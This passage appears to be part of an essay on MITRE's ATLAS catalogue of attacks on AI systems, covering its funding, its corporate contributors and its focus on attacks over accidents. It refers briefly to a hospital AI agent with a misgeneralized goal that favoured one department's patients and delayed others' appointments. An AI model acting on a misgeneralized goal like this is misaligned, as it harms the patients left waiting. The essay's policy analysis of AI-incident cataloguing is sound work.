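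The hospital's fault has received less attention than the spectacular failures. An agent's favouritism towards one department's patients is close to the bias that Kyle excluded. He assigned bias and AI assurance to other parts of his department, so the British government hadn't abandoned the subject. But a security institute seems likely to take an interest in a misgeneralized goal only when it leads to something resembling an attack or threatens a catastrophe.

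### Who supports MITRE's catalogues, and whose problems get in

MITRE has helped bring ideas from AI safety into government by calling for alignment research and assurance plans in its policy papers. But ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks, spreads more easily than the rest of its work on AI, because agencies and companies can adopt it immediately, whereas a research proposal needs funding.

For example, MITRE announced that the research centers it was setting up with NIST would use ATLAS, ATT&CK, its attack-emulation software Caldera and its AI lab, so some of its assurance methods may spread with the catalogues. Mark Peters, MITRE's chief executive, said the partnership would help ensure America's "technological and marketplace dominance", which resembles the US center's stated aim of "dominance" in international standards. NIST (2026) announced in August that it would carry out two projects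 for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation, through its centers for manufacturing and critical infrastructure, which are apparently the ones it set up with MITRE.

An organization that depends on government sponsors has good reason to adopt their language, though this doesn't show that sponsors decide what goes into ATLAS. The legal rules on conflicts of interest protect MITRE somewhat from commercial pressure, but less from a sponsor that changes its priorities or stops paying.

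In April 2025, MITRE nearly lost federal funding for CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that it runs. MITRE warned that the funding was about to expire, and CISA extended the contract at the last moment. Security teams around the world use CVE numbers to make sure they mean the same flaw, so even a short interruption could have caused confusion. The episode showed that wide use doesn't guarantee stable funding for a MITRE catalogue.

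MITRE's advisory council for ATT&CK was formed ten months later, perhaps partly in response. MITRE asked it to advise on the programme's sustainability, among other things, but didn't mention CVE. Apart from MITRE's own staff, its members come mostly from security companies, large technology firms and the security departments of other businesses. They are well placed to judge whether ATT&CK describes intruders accurately, but no member's job title suggests expertise in how AI models acquire the wrong goals.

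ATLAS depends more directly on companies through the Secure AI project. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for contributing to the phase that ended in April 2026, but they don't distinguish contributions of money from those of staff time and material.

| Type of company | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Banks | Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Standard Chartered |
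| Security companies | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
| Technology, consulting, telecoms and industry | Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Siemens, Sopra Steria, Verizon Business |
| Healthcare | HCA Healthcare |

These companies have good reasons to care about attacks, since banks lose money to fraud and security companies sell protection against intruders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train many of the most capable models, aren't on the list. Neither are any groups that represent patients, borrowers or job applicants, who are often the people harmed when an AI system works badly.

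The entries seem to follow the same pattern, although the number of cases is small. Three of the four incidents ATLAS added in the first seven months of 2026 involved attacks on the products or services of Amazon, Microsoft or Anthropic. Large companies have the logs to discover an attack and the staff to write it up. A patient whose appointment comes a month late has no such resources and may never learn that an AI agent chose the date.

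The ATLAS format would exclude the hospital's fault whoever paid for the project, so the contributors aren't keeping other problems out. They have more influence over whether MITRE ever changes the format or builds a companion catalogue for accidents. HCA Healthcare, which runs hospitals, has perhaps the clearest reason to ask for such a catalogue.
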